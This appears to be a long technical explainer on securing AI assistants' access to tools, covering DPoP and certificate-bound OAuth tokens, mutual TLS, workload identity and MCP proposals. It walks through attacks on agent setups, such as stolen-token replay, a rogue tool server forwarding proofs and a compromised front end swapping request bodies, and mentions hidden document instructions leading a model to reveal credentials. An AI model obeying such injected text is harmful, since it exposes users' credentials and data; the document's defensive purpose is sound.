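A client that checks every address can still lose its token to malware or to a log that records it. If the token is bound to a key, a thief who finds it in a log can't use it without the private key, which the client never sends.

OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the client adds a signed statement to each request. Certificate-bound tokens rely on the encrypted connection that carries the request.

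### How DPoP works

Fett, Campbell and colleagues define DPoP in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, which became an internet standard, RFC 9449, in September 2023. In the board-deck case, it would work as follows:

1. The assistant generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it exchanges the one-time code for a token, it encloses a proof. This is a short statement that contains the public key and that the assistant has signed with the private key.
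3. The login system checks the proof and computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the public key. It writes the fingerprint into the access token and signs the token as usual.
4. For every request to the file store, the assistant signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The file store checks the token, checks the proof, and compares the public key in the proof with the fingerprint in the token.

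If the token is a random string with no readable fields, the file store asks the login system for the fingerprint.

Each request now has two headers, `Authorization: DPoP <token>` and `DPoP: <proof>`. Fett and colleagues give a decoded specimen of a proof:

| Field | Value in the specimen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | dpop+jwt | The statement is a DPoP proof |
| `alg` | ES256 | The method of signing |
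| `jwk` | A public key, written as two long coordinates | The sender's public key |
| `jti` | e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB | A unique number, new for each proof |
| `htm` | GET | The HTTP method of the request |
| `htu` | https://resource.example.org/protectedresource | The address of the request |
| `iat` | 1562262618 | The time of signing, 17:50:18 UTC on 4 July 2019 |
| `ath` | fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo | A hash of the access token |

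The signature covers all of these fields, so nobody can change one without the private key. The hash of the token matters when a client uses one key for several tokens. Suppose an assistant holds one token for Ana's files and another for Ben's, both tied to the same key. Without the hash, someone who captured a proof made for Ana's token could use it with Ben's.

### A thief's request, check by check

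Suppose malware copies the assistant's DPoP token from an employee's laptop but not the private key. The thief makes a new key pair and signs a careful proof for the board deck. The file store may run its checks in any order, with these results:

| Check | What the thief's proof contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A signature that matches the enclosed public key | Passes, because the thief holds that key pair |
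| Method and address | The file store's address and the right method | Passes |
| Time | The current time | Passes |
| Unique number | A number the file store has not seen | Passes |
| Hash of the token | The hash of the stolen token | Passes, because anyone with the token can compute it |
| Fingerprint | The thief's public key | Fails, because the token contains the fingerprint of the assistant's key |

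The thief could enclose the assistant's public key instead, since every proof contains it. The fingerprint would then match, but the thief could not sign the proof without the assistant's private key. If the thief replaced the fingerprint in the token, the login system's signature on the token would no longer be valid. Finding a different key with the same fingerprint is not feasible with current hash functions.

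DPoP also protects the refresh tokens of public clients such as desktop assistants. The authorization server must tie these tokens to the client's key and check a new proof at each renewal. A thief who copies only the refresh token therefore cannot use it to get new access tokens, even when rotation would not detect the theft.

An authorization server can tie only the refresh token to a key and keep issuing bearer access tokens. This helps if the tool servers do not support DPoP yet. A thief could not use a stolen refresh token without the key, but could use a stolen access token until it expired.

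### Why a rogue server cannot pass the token on

DPoP also stops the slide tool that used false metadata to obtain a token for the company's file store. The client sends the slide tool a valid token with the file store as its audience, but the proof the client signs for that request contains the address `https://slides.example.net/mcp`.

The slide tool forwards both the token and the proof to the file store. The signature, fingerprint and token hash are all correct, and the proof may be only a second old. The file store still refuses the request because the address in the proof is not the file store's. If the slide tool changes that address, the signature no longer matches.

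Some servers require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server recently sent to the client. The slide tool could get a nonce from the file store and present it to the client as its own. The file store would still reject the resulting proof, because the client would have signed the nonce together with the slide tool's address.

This protection depends on the client writing the address it is contacting into the proof. A client that instead copied the file store's address from the false metadata would give the slide tool the proof it needed to use the token at the file store. The file store must also compare the address in the proof with its own public address. If it sits behind a front-end computer, it may have only an internal address to compare.

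Audience checks are meant to stop the same kind of replay, but Fett and colleagues describe them as "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments" and consider key-bound tokens more robust. The slide-tool case supports their view, because the token's audience was correct and only the proof revealed the attack.

### Certificate-bound tokens

RFC 8705, an internet standard from 2020, ties the token to a certificate that the client presents when it sets up the encrypted connection. During setup, the client and the server each prove that they hold a private key, a technique called mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the access token's `x5t#S256` field.

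When the client later connects to the tool server, it presents the same certificate and again proves that it holds the private key. The tool server hashes the certificate and compares the result with the hash in the token. A thief can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot complete the connection without the key. The slide tool would also fail, because it lacks the key and cannot reuse the client's proof on another connection.

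| | DPoP | Certificate-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| What the token contains | A hash of the client's public key | A hash of the client's certificate |
| Where the key sits | In the application's own key storage or the browser's | Where the software that opens connections can use it, often a server's certificate store |
| When the client proves possession | With every request | When it sets up the connection |
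| What a proxy must do | Forward an additional header | Pass on the certificate details if the encrypted connection ends there |
| Protection for the message body | None beyond ordinary HTTPS | The connection ties the body to the client's key, up to the point where encryption ends |
| Most suitable clients | Desktop, mobile and browser applications | Hosted agents and services whose operators manage certificates |

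Proxies cause trouble for both methods. With certificate-bound tokens, a proxy that ends the encrypted connection in front of the tool server has to tell the server which certificate the client used, usually in a header. It must delete any such header that arrives from outside, or a thief could forge one. A company proxy that decrypts employees' traffic for inspection breaks this method because it does not hold the client's private key.

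DPoP proofs can travel through such proxies only if each proxy forwards the header. Many intermediaries remove non-standard headers by default, according to *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), a draft for an alternative to DPoP. The draft adds that a single proxy that drops the header silently removes the protection, but this is true only if the tool server accepts requests without a proof. A server that enforces DPoP refuses them, so a dropped header causes legitimate requests to fail visibly.

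*DPoP (Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession at the Application Layer)*, from the documentation for the open-source login system Janssen Server, recommends mutual TLS wherever possible and DPoP for cases such as browser applications, with no exception for agents. Mutual TLS suits a hosted agent that calls a few company services, because the connection protects whole messages and leaves no separate proof to capture. DPoP better suits a desktop assistant that connects to unfamiliar tool servers, because the assistant can generate its own key and the tool server needs no special connection settings.

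Clients also have to replace their certificates, and a token bound to the old certificate stops working when they do, so the client has to request another token. This adds little work when tokens last five minutes, but it can interrupt an agent that renews its certificate in the middle of a long task.

### When the thief has the key too

If the client stores its private key in the same file as its token, malware can copy both. The thief can then sign new proofs on another computer, and the file store cannot distinguish them from the assistant's. Many computers and phones have protected storage that lets a program sign with a key but not copy it. Developers have to use that storage to get the full benefit of DPoP.

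In the Drift case, the attackers took tokens from Drift's own cloud systems. Key-bound tokens would have stopped them only if Drift had kept the private keys somewhere the attackers could not copy them. With keys in separate signing hardware, the attackers would have had to keep requesting signatures from Drift's systems, which would have given Drift more chances to notice them.

Protected storage does not stop an attacker who can run code inside the client, because the attacker can have the client sign proofs without copying the key. The attacker can also have the client sign proofs dated in the future, then use them elsewhere after the client has gone offline. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and takes them home to avoid the bank's audit controls.

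A short token lifetime helps because each proof contains the hash of one token, so an attacker cannot prepare proofs for a token that the authorization server has not issued yet. To make two calls a second for the whole life of a one-hour token, an attacker would have to prepare 7,200 proofs. For a five-minute token, 600 would be enough, but they would all be useless after five minutes.

Nonces close the gap more directly. An attacker cannot predict the nonce that a server will require in an hour, so proofs prepared earlier will not contain it. The client needs an additional exchange with the server whenever it does not have a current nonce. Curity's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)* describes a login product that always requires a nonce. Fett and colleagues make nonces optional but advise servers that don't use them to avoid long-lived DPoP tokens.

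An attacker's code running inside a client may also be able to start a new login that needs no action from the user, and have the resulting token tied to the attacker's own key. The attacker could then use that token from another computer until it expired.

The client can also tie the one-time code to its key by including the key's fingerprint in the login request. An attacker who finds the code in a log then cannot redeem it with a different key. This does not reliably prevent the mix-up attack, because in that attack, the attacker writes the request that reaches the honest login system and can put a different fingerprint in it.

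### Reusing a captured proof

A log that records request headers may contain both the token and the proof. A thief can send both again without the private key, so the tool server has to recognise a used proof. Servers must accept a proof only for a limited time after signing, preferably seconds or minutes. A server can store each proof's unique number for that time and refuse any proof whose number it has already seen.

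DPoP does not require servers to keep this list. A large service may run on many computers with no shared memory, so one computer may not know that another has already accepted a proof. If the service accepts proofs for 60 seconds, a program watching the log has most of a minute to try them on another computer. The thief has the same opportunity against a single computer that doesn't keep the list.

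A flaw in Spring Security, a widely used toolkit for protecting Java applications, shows how such a list can fail. Spring (2026) disclosed on 20 August that the toolkit stored the numbers of used proofs in a list of limited size. An attacker who had intercepted a proof could flood the server with dummy requests until it deleted that proof's number to make room. The server would then accept the proof a second time. Spring rated the flaw as high severity and released fixes for versions 6.5, 7.0 and 7.1.

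The list held 1,000 entries, according to HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-41707*. One hundred agents each making two calls a second would fill it in five seconds, so a busy server might discard a proof even without an attack. HeroDevs notes that the server set each entry to expire after an hour, but the size limit caused entries to be removed long before then. The fix lets developers choose the size of the list and where to store it.

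A server that keeps a complete list may also refuse legitimate requests. If a connection fails and the client repeats its request with the same proof, the server may treat it as a replay, so the client should sign a new proof for each attempt. A new proof does not make it safe to repeat a payment, because the server will accept the second request as a new one.

### The part of the request that nobody signs

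A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body or its other headers. Fett and colleagues limited the coverage to keep DPoP simple, because computers that relay HTTP messages can make harmless changes that would invalidate a broader signature.

The gap is wider in MCP than in many other services. An ordinary web service may use one address for reading a document and another for deleting it, so a proof for the first does not work for the second. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to a single address by POST, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The DPoP checks therefore cannot distinguish a proof for reading the board deck from a proof for deleting it.

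Suppose an attacker controls the front-end computer where the encrypted connection ends. The assistant sends a call to read the deck. The attacker intercepts it, replaces the body with a call to email the deck to an outside address, and forwards it with the original token and proof. The file store has not received the proof's unique number before, so the request passes every DPoP check. The token's scope is the only remaining limit, and it stops the request only if it excludes sending email.

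Ordinary HTTPS prevents this between the client and the front-end server, which is why DPoP requires it. An organisation that does not trust everything behind that server also needs a signature over the request body. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026) proposes tying tokens to keys with an existing standard for signing HTTP messages, which can also cover a hash of the body. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

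### Servers that ignore the key

A thief can omit the proof and send a DPoP token under the old `Bearer` label. A tool server that supports both kinds of token must refuse it. But a server that predates DPoP will probably accept the token, because it does not recognise the fingerprint field, and the rules for these tokens require servers to ignore fields they do not recognise.

A tool server can accept a key-bound token without checking for proof that the sender holds the key. Fett and colleagues regard this as useful during an upgrade, because a company can issue key-bound tokens before all its tool servers support them. However, a thief can use a stolen token at any server that accepts it without checking. An inventory of issued tokens would not reveal the problem, because all the tokens would contain key fingerprints.

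An upgrade can also turn the check off. Spring Security checked DPoP proofs by default from version 6.5, according to DZone. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* warns that applications on version 7.1 can silently stop enforcing DPoP until their developers add a call to `.dPoP()`. A team that upgrades its tool server without adding that call could lose the protection.

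A server that ignores proofs can still answer correct requests, so testing with a correct client may not reveal the problem. The team needs to send requests that should fail, such as one without a proof, one signed with a different key and one that presents the token as a bearer token. These tests belong in the routine checks before every upgrade.

The authorization server can also issue a token that isn't tied to the client's key. Curity's product, for example, does this for some kinds of request even when the client sends a proof. The server labels each token either `DPoP` or `Bearer`, and a client that depends on the protection must discard any reply not labeled `DPoP`.

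Clients would find it easier to insist on DPoP if they knew in advance which servers require it. A tool server can already announce in its metadata that it requires DPoP tokens. Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP* proposes a matching announcement for authorization servers. These announcements cannot protect a user from a rogue server, because it can publish different ones.

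### A key does not have a name

A valid proof shows that the sender holds the same key as the party that obtained the token, but not who that party is. A stranger who registers a client under a false name can also generate a key pair and, once an employee approves the request, receive a genuine token tied to it. The file store would then accept the stranger's requests, though it would reject those from anyone who stole only the token.

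Fett and colleagues state that DPoP is not a method of client authentication. If an authorization server needs to verify the client's identity, it has to do so separately when it issues the token, for example by checking a signature against a key that the client's maker has published. DPoP does not cryptographically tie this identity check to the DPoP check; the two are linked only because the client sends the proofs for both over the same encrypted connection.

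A certificate can contain a name, but binding a token to the certificate does not guarantee that anyone has verified that name. RFC 8705 allows clients to sign their own certificates, and the hash comparison works the same way whether a trusted authority issued the certificate or an attacker just made it.

Continuity is still useful, particularly for telling apart copies of the same software. Copies that share one client ID can each generate their own key. If the file store logs the key fingerprints, an administrator can tell when two requests for the same employee's files came from different copies. The administrator may then be able to block the copy on a forgotten test machine without cutting off the employee's laptop. A fingerprint is evidence of a particular machine only if someone recorded which machine generated the key.

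DPoP also relies on HTTPS to verify the server's identity. The client proves to the tool server that it holds a key, but the server does not sign anything. An impostor at `files-example.com` can therefore ignore a valid proof and keep whatever the assistant sends.

### Where MCP stands

Key-bound tokens are already standard in some other systems. WorkOS reports that Bluesky's social network protocol requires DPoP for every authorized request, and that FAPI 2.0, the security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two methods. MCP's core rules still use bearer tokens. Under its specification, developers are to follow OAuth 2.1's security practices, which WorkOS says recommend key-bound tokens. The specification does not, however, define how MCP clients and servers should agree to use DPoP.

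SEP-1932, one of MCP's numbered change proposals, would add DPoP. In March 2026 it was under review but outside the project's four main priorities. Model Context Protocol (2026) listed it among work "on the horizon", which the lead maintainers would consider as time permitted. Neither the July specification nor the two official authorization extensions listed that month included DPoP.

The proposal became a higher priority in August, when Model Context Protocol (2026) published a roadmap that made agent identity one of five priority areas and included plans to finalize DPoP and encourage its adoption. The stated reason was that MCP's authorization assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents running in the cloud.

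DPoP was unfinished and its working group was still forming when Model Context Protocol (2026) updated the roadmap on 16 November. The next release of the specification has moved from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final by mid-January. DPoP is not guaranteed to be in that release, and the roadmap describes its contents as current thinking rather than firm commitments.

Developers who control both the client and the server can use DPoP now. In *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider*, damienbod (2025) used existing software for the login system and the proof checks to build an MCP server that requires a valid DPoP token at every address. A company could do the same for its own assistant and file store. Another supplier's assistant could not connect unless its developers had also added DPoP.

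### Proofs without HTTP

DPoP relies on HTTP methods, addresses and headers, so it must be adapted to work with other protocols. *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025) proposed a version for any protocol, but the draft expired in March 2026.

In a more recent draft, Ambekar's Enveloped Proof of Possession (EPOP), the client puts the token inside a signed envelope and sends both as a single object, so a proxy cannot forward the token without the proof. The draft covers several message systems and lists MCP as one of its uses. Ambekar published the latest revision on 23 July 2026. It expires in January 2027 and is not a standard.

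MCP may come to have less need for a separate design to carry DPoP headers. Its remote servers already use HTTP, and its roadmap includes a plan for local servers to use HTTP as well, over the same direct channel that now carries their text messages. That channel could then carry the DPoP headers too. Local servers also usually take their credentials from the computer's settings, so a client would often have no token to protect there.

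EPOP's flexibility also creates a weakness, because in the May version of the draft, the field naming the intended server is optional, and a server checks it only if the client includes it. Suppose the assistant leaves it out and sends the slide tool an envelope containing the file-store token. The slide tool could forward the envelope to the file store, which would find a valid signature, the right key and a unique number it had never seen.

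## What does mutual authentication add, and how is it done?

A key-bound token lets the file store confirm that the same key holder has returned, but not who that holder is. It also gives the client no information about the file store. With mutual authentication, each party proves its identity to the other. How useful that proof is depends on what it covers.

### Four levels of authentication

Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist, set out a scale for this in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (1997). Suppose the file store completes an exchange that it believes it had with the company's assistant. Lowe's levels describe what must then be true:

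| Level | What the file store can conclude |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | The assistant has taken part in the protocol at some time, perhaps with a different server |
| Weak agreement | The assistant believed it was dealing with the file store |
| Non-injective agreement | The assistant was acting as the client, and both sides have the same values for a stated set of data, such as the tool's name and arguments |
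| Injective agreement | Each exchange that the file store accepts matches a different exchange by the assistant, so one request cannot count twice |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. The difference between the last two matters most for actions such as payments. Non-injective agreement guarantees that the assistant asked the payment server to pay a certain invoice, but an attacker could replay the request and make the server pay twice.

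The levels apply separately in each direction. A protocol can give the client injective agreement with the server while giving the server almost no assurance about the client. The levels also don't require an exchange to be recent, so a protocol needs a timestamp or a fresh random number to show that it is.

### The level that each credential reaches

A bearer token establishes at most aliveness for the tool server. If the authorization server verified the client when it issued the token, the client was running at that moment. If the client registered itself under a name nobody checked, the token does not show even that. The token never shows weak agreement, which requires that the client believed it was dealing with this server. When the slide tool replayed the assistant's token at the file store, the assistant believed it was dealing with the slide tool, not the file store.

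A DPoP proof contains the server's address, the request method and a hash of the token, so the client and the tool server agree on those three things. If the server also refuses any proof it has seen before, the agreement is injective, meaning that each proof the server accepts corresponds to a separate request by the client. The proof does not cover the request body, where MCP puts the tool's name and arguments. It also identifies the client only as the holder of a key, and possibly no one has verified who that holder is.

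Mutual TLS, in which both sides prove that they hold a private key, can give injective agreement in both directions. The agreement covers both certificates and the keys that encrypt the connection, so it also covers everything the two sides send over that connection. It does not extend beyond the point where the encrypted connection ends, and the names in the certificates are only as reliable as the authorities that issued the certificates.

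### A mutual protocol that worked in one direction

A protocol intended to provide mutual authentication can still reach only the lowest level. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) reports this problem in a system that laboratories use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The laboratory's software, called the synthesizer, checks each order against a secret database of dangerous sequences, with the help of several key servers. The servers limit each synthesizer's daily queries to stop anyone from extracting the database by making huge numbers of them.

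SecureDNA's developers wrote their own protocol for the two sides to identify each other:

1. The synthesizer opens an ordinary encrypted connection, which verifies only the server.
2. It sends a random number and a certificate containing its public key.
3. The server replies with its own random number, its own certificate and a cookie for later requests. It signs the two random numbers and its certificate.
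4. The synthesizer returns the cookie and signs the two random numbers and its own certificate.

The synthesizer's signature does not cover the server's certificate or the cookie, so it does not show which server the synthesizer meant to address. When an honest synthesizer connects to a rogue key server, the rogue server can open a second connection to an honest key server and pass on the synthesizer's certificate and random number. The honest server replies with a random number, which the rogue server presents to the synthesizer as its own. The synthesizer signs, the rogue server forwards the signature, and the honest server accepts the rogue server as the synthesizer. The rogue server can then use up the synthesizer's query allowance, and the records will show the synthesizer's name.

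The researchers described the protocol to a program that searches for every essentially different way an exchange can run, including runs with an attacker in the middle. The program found no attack on the synthesizer's side but found this one on the server's side, and the researchers then built a working version. They judged that the custom protocol added only aliveness to what the ordinary encrypted connection already provided.

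They rate the risk as low, because an attacker must first get a synthesizer to connect to a rogue server, and SecureDNA monitors for unusual volumes of queries. To fix the flaw, each side now signs both certificates and the cookie as well as the random numbers, which took about five lines of code and no extra cryptographic operations. The same search found no attack on the repaired protocol in either direction.

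In 1995, Lowe found a similar attack on a 17-year-old protocol. In audience injection, a rogue authorization server reuses a client's signed statement elsewhere. This also works because the statement does not name the right recipient. When a supplier describes a tool server as mutually authenticated, a buyer should therefore ask exactly what each side signs.

### The mutual TLS handshake

Sherman and colleagues' first recommendation was to replace the custom protocol with mutual TLS. In its current version, TLS 1.3, the two sides exchange these messages before the client sends any request:

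| Sender | Message | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Client | ClientHello | A random number, the encryption methods it supports and a temporary public key |
| Server | ServerHello | Its own random number, its choice of method and its own temporary public key |
| Server | EncryptedExtensions | Further settings |
| Server | CertificateRequest | A request for the client's certificate, often with a list of the authorities the server trusts |
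| Server | Certificate | The server's certificate |
| Server | CertificateVerify | A signature over a hash of all the messages so far |
| Server | Finished | A check value that only someone with the connection's secret can compute |
| Client | Certificate | The client's certificate |
| Client | CertificateVerify | A signature over a hash of all the messages so far, including the server's certificate |
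| Client | Finished | The client's own check value |

After the first two messages, each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. Both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute, and use it to encrypt everything that follows. An ordinary HTTPS connection works the same way, except that the server sends no CertificateRequest and the client sends no certificate or signature.

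The client's signature prevents the attack on SecureDNA. Suppose the slide tool receives a connection from the assistant and tries to forward the assistant's signature to the file store. The assistant has signed a hash of messages that include the slide tool's certificate and temporary key. The file store's record of its connection contains a different certificate and key, so the hashes differ and the file store rejects the signature.

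A server can request a client certificate without requiring one. TLS lets a client answer with an empty certificate message, and the server decides whether to continue. If the developers configured the server to continue, it authenticates clients that present a certificate but also admits clients that don't. A test using a client with a valid certificate would not reveal this, so the team also needs to try connecting without one.

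TLS checks certificates only during the handshake. If a client's certificate expires at noon, a connection it opened at 11:59 stays open until one side closes it. TLS 1.3 also has an optional fast mode that lets a returning client send its first request with its first handshake message. An attacker can replay that request, so a payment server should leave the mode off.

If the server uses an ordinary web certificate, a client using mutual TLS verifies only the server's domain name, as it would with HTTPS, and the impostor at `files-example.com` can obtain a valid certificate for its own domain. A company gets more protection if it runs its own certificate authority and configures its agents to accept only a certificate issued by that authority for the file store's exact name, because the impostor cannot get such a certificate.

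### How a running agent gets its certificate

An agent needs a private key and a certificate to use mutual TLS. If an administrator copies them onto the machine by hand, they become another long-term secret that someone can steal. An IETF draft on workload identity describes the alternative the industry has moved towards, in which the platform running a program confirms the program's identity, so the program needs no stored password.

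*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for agents, which it treats as a kind of workload, or running program. Each agent gets a single lasting name and short-lived credentials that tie the name to a key. The paper's main example is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, where a name looks like `spiffe://example.com/board-agent`. Here `example.com` is the trust domain, meaning the organisation or system whose authority issues the credentials, and `board-agent` identifies the program.

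Suppose the company runs a hosted agent that summarises board documents every night. With SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, the agent gets its certificate as follows:

1. An administrator writes a rule that gives the name `board-agent` to any program that runs in a certain group, under a certain service account and from a certain software image.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to the central issuer which machine it is running on, for example with a signed statement from the cloud provider.
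3. The agent starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local channel. It does not present a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which program is at the other end of the channel, and asks the platform which group, account and image that program belongs to.
5. If the answers satisfy every condition in the rule, the agent receives a private key and a short-lived certificate.
6. The helper renews both before the certificate expires.

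Steps 2 and 4 are called attestation. They make this helper safer than one that gives a token to any local program that requests one, because an attacker's script on the same machine would not match the rule.

The protection depends on how the administrator writes the rule. If the rule specifies only the group, every program in the group gets the same name, and the file store cannot distinguish the board agent from a test program. If the rule specifies the exact software image, the agent loses its identity at the next software update unless someone also updates the rule. Attestation also describes the program only as it was when the platform started it, so an attacker who later takes control of the running agent can use its certificate.

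Kasselman and colleagues let each organisation choose what type of evidence to require. A low-risk agent may need only confirmation from its platform, while a high-risk one may need several independent signals, such as evidence from a security chip. They also forbid letting the language model access the agent's credentials, because hidden instructions in a document could cause it to reveal them. The surrounding software should hold the key and set up the connection.

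The draft is not yet a standard, but it is gaining support. According to the IETF page for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, a working group adopted the text, and by September 2026 a new draft under the group's name had replaced it.

### Using a workload identity to request a token

The board agent's SPIFFE certificate would let it connect to the company's own file store, but it would still need an access token. Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, propose that the agent use its SPIFFE identity to request one, in place of a client secret. They allow three kinds of credential:

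| Credential | How the client proves its identity to the authorization server | What a thief could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement (JWT-SVID) | Sends the statement | Use it at the same authorization server until it expires |
| Certificate (X.509-SVID) | Uses mutual TLS | Nothing without the private key |
| Signed statement tied to a key (WIT-SVID) | Sends the statement and signs a fresh proof | Nothing without the private key |

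In the draft's examples, the plain signed statement lasts five minutes and the other two credentials last about an hour. The plain statement is a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains it can use it. But to prevent audience injection, the authorization server must check that the statement's audience field contains only the server's own issuer identifier.

The draft would also help authorization servers recognise running copies of a client. A client's metadata document can contain a pattern such as `spiffe://example.org/client/*`, which matches `client/123` and `client/124`. Many copies could then share one metadata document while each authenticates under its own name.

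An authorization server needs the trust domain's public keys to check these credentials, but the draft is not yet consistent about where to get them. One part requires an administrator to configure the address of the keys by hand, while another lets the client's metadata document supply it. If the server relied on the document alone, an attacker could pass the check with their own document, keys and matching credentials, having proved only that they control a web address. The draft's general rule that the two organisations must establish trust beforehand would prevent this.

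An IETF working group is developing the draft as a proposed standard. The June 2026 version still contains an unanswered note from its editors and expires on 17 December 2026 unless they replace it. The draft covers only the request for a token, not the token's later use.

### MCP's workload identity proposal

A related MCP proposal, SEP-1933, would let the platform running a cloud-based agent confirm the agent's identity in a short-lived signed statement. The agent would exchange this statement for an access token without a user having to approve anything in a browser. The proposal dates from 5 December 2025, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), and was in review when the March 2026 MCP roadmap came out.

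*Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft by Carleton (2026), describes a compatible scheme in more detail. Carleton works at Anthropic and is one of the MCP maintainers responsible for agent identity, but the draft does not represent the company's position. It starts from a practical problem. A customer may create dozens of agents on one platform, one for each team or project, and the people who create them usually cannot issue credentials for the services the agents use. All the agents therefore end up sharing one credential, and the services cannot tell them apart.

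In Carleton's scheme, the customer's administrator tells each service once which issuer to trust. The platform can then create agents without contacting the service. When a new agent needs a token, the platform signs a statement containing the agent's permanent ID, the service's authorization server as the audience, and an expiry time (five minutes later in the example). The authorization server checks the signature and issues an access token, even though it has never seen that agent. If a customer has 200 agents that each use the same 12 services, the administrator makes 12 entries instead of 2,400.

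The platform has to use a separate issuer for each customer. If all customers shared one, a service that checked only the issuer would accept another customer's agents. Carleton is stricter here than the MCP proposal, which recommends but does not require separate signing keys for each customer.

In this scheme, short lifetimes limit how long a retired agent keeps its access. Authorization servers must not issue refresh tokens, so an agent has to return to its platform for a new statement. When a customer retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. If statements and access tokens each last five minutes, the agent loses access within ten minutes, and nobody has to send a cancellation to any of the 12 services.

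But the signed statement is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can exchange it for an access token until the statement expires. Carleton lists this as an open problem and suggests tying the access tokens to a key or giving each agent its own key.

SEP-1933 is still a proposal. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of its August roadmap, servers should be able to recognise agents through existing standards instead of "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". The 16 November roadmap assigns the proposal to the same unfinished working group as DPoP. Older proposals also need a sponsor and a place in the review queue before their next formal review, which leaves little time before the January deadline for the March 2027 release.

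Adopting SEP-1933 would not give MCP mutual authentication between clients and tool servers, because the proposal covers only how an agent gets a token. According to its charter, the group that discusses MCP authorization leaves mutual TLS to the transport group and the identity of tool servers to the registry projects. The transport group's deliverables in the November roadmap include HTTP for local servers and better caching, but not mutual TLS.

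### Signing the messages themselves

When a gateway terminates the client's encrypted connection, the tool server can use mutual TLS to verify the gateway, but it has to rely on the gateway to identify the client.

If the client signs the message itself, the signature can pass through the gateway. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method in which the client signs parts of each HTTP request, including a hash of the body, and attaches a credential that ties its name to its public key. This would stop the attack in which a compromised front-end computer replaces a request to read the board deck with one to email it, because the new body would have a different hash, which the attacker could not sign.

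The signature protects only the parts of the request that the client signs. In this method, the standard field for the request's target normally contains the path, such as `/mcp`, but not the server's name. If the client does not sign the name separately, the slide tool could forward a signed request to a file store that uses the same path, much as the rogue key server forwarded a signature in SecureDNA. Signed messages are also not tied to a connection, so the recipient needs an expiry time and a record of used messages to detect replays.

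The NSA recommends putting signatures in the JSON text of MCP messages, which contains the tool's name and arguments, because MCP itself cannot detect a changed message. It also recommends giving each message an expiry time and data that lets the recipient recognise a replay. The agency gave this advice in May 2026, based on the November 2025 rules. The July revision strengthened authorization in other ways, such as the issuer check. For general guidance on agent security, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre published in April 2026.

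Suppose the assistant sends a payment tool a signed message containing the server's name, the invoice, the amount, a unique number and an expiry time 60 seconds away. The tool can recognise a replay by its repeated number, as with a DPoP proof, and an attacker cannot change the invoice or the amount without invalidating the signature.

The reply needs a signature too, and that signature should cover a hash of the request. Sherman and colleagues found that SecureDNA's replies were not tied to the queries they answered. If the system had allowed a client to reconnect with the same encryption keys, an attacker could have replaced a "dangerous" reply with a harmless one from an earlier query. SecureDNA does not allow such reconnections, so the attack remained hypothetical. A gateway that decrypts MCP traffic could swap two unsigned replies without any reconnection.

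A signature on a JSON message will fail if a gateway rewrites the message with different spacing or field order, even though the content is the same. Both sides therefore need to agree on one exact form to sign, or the client has to sign the original text and the gateway has to forward it unchanged.

### SMCP and other designs for MCP

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more secure version of MCP that combines several of these ideas. A central registry checks users, agents, tool servers and data sources, and gives each a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. The two parties to an exchange verify each other's credentials before they start. Each request includes a record of who authorised it, how risky it is and which earlier requests led to it. The tool server signs its response.

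Nobody had built or tested SMCP when the researchers published the design in February 2026. They list reference implementations as future work and present one illustrative use case with no measurements. Their table matches 26 kinds of attack, including prompt injection and credential theft, to the parts of the design that the researchers expect to stop them, but they did not try any of the attacks.

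Hou and colleagues require the party making a request to sign a challenge, through mutual TLS or in some other way, but their design does not specify what the signature must cover, which is the detail SecureDNA got wrong. The design could reach injective agreement with mutual TLS, but might reach only aliveness with a custom exchange. Their sample request contains a timestamp but no signature, although their sample response is signed. Developers would also have to adapt the design to the July 2026 rules, because the design attaches each party's identity to a session and MCP has since removed protocol sessions.

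An attacker who controlled the registry could issue valid credentials for any agent or tool server. Competing companies would also have to agree on who runs it. A company could avoid that dispute by running a registry for its own agents and tools.

Another proposal, MCPS, would place MCP messages in signed envelopes. It is a draft on the IETF site and not part of MCP.

### What certificates cost to run

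Certificates suit hosted agents because the platform can see which program is asking for one, but a desktop assistant runs on a computer the assistant's maker does not control. A company can issue certificates to the laptops it manages and keep the private keys in protected hardware, but someone still has to enrol each laptop and withdraw its certificate if it is lost. Home users have no administrator to do this. An unfamiliar tool server also will not accept a certificate from the assistant's maker unless the server's operator has already decided to trust that maker.

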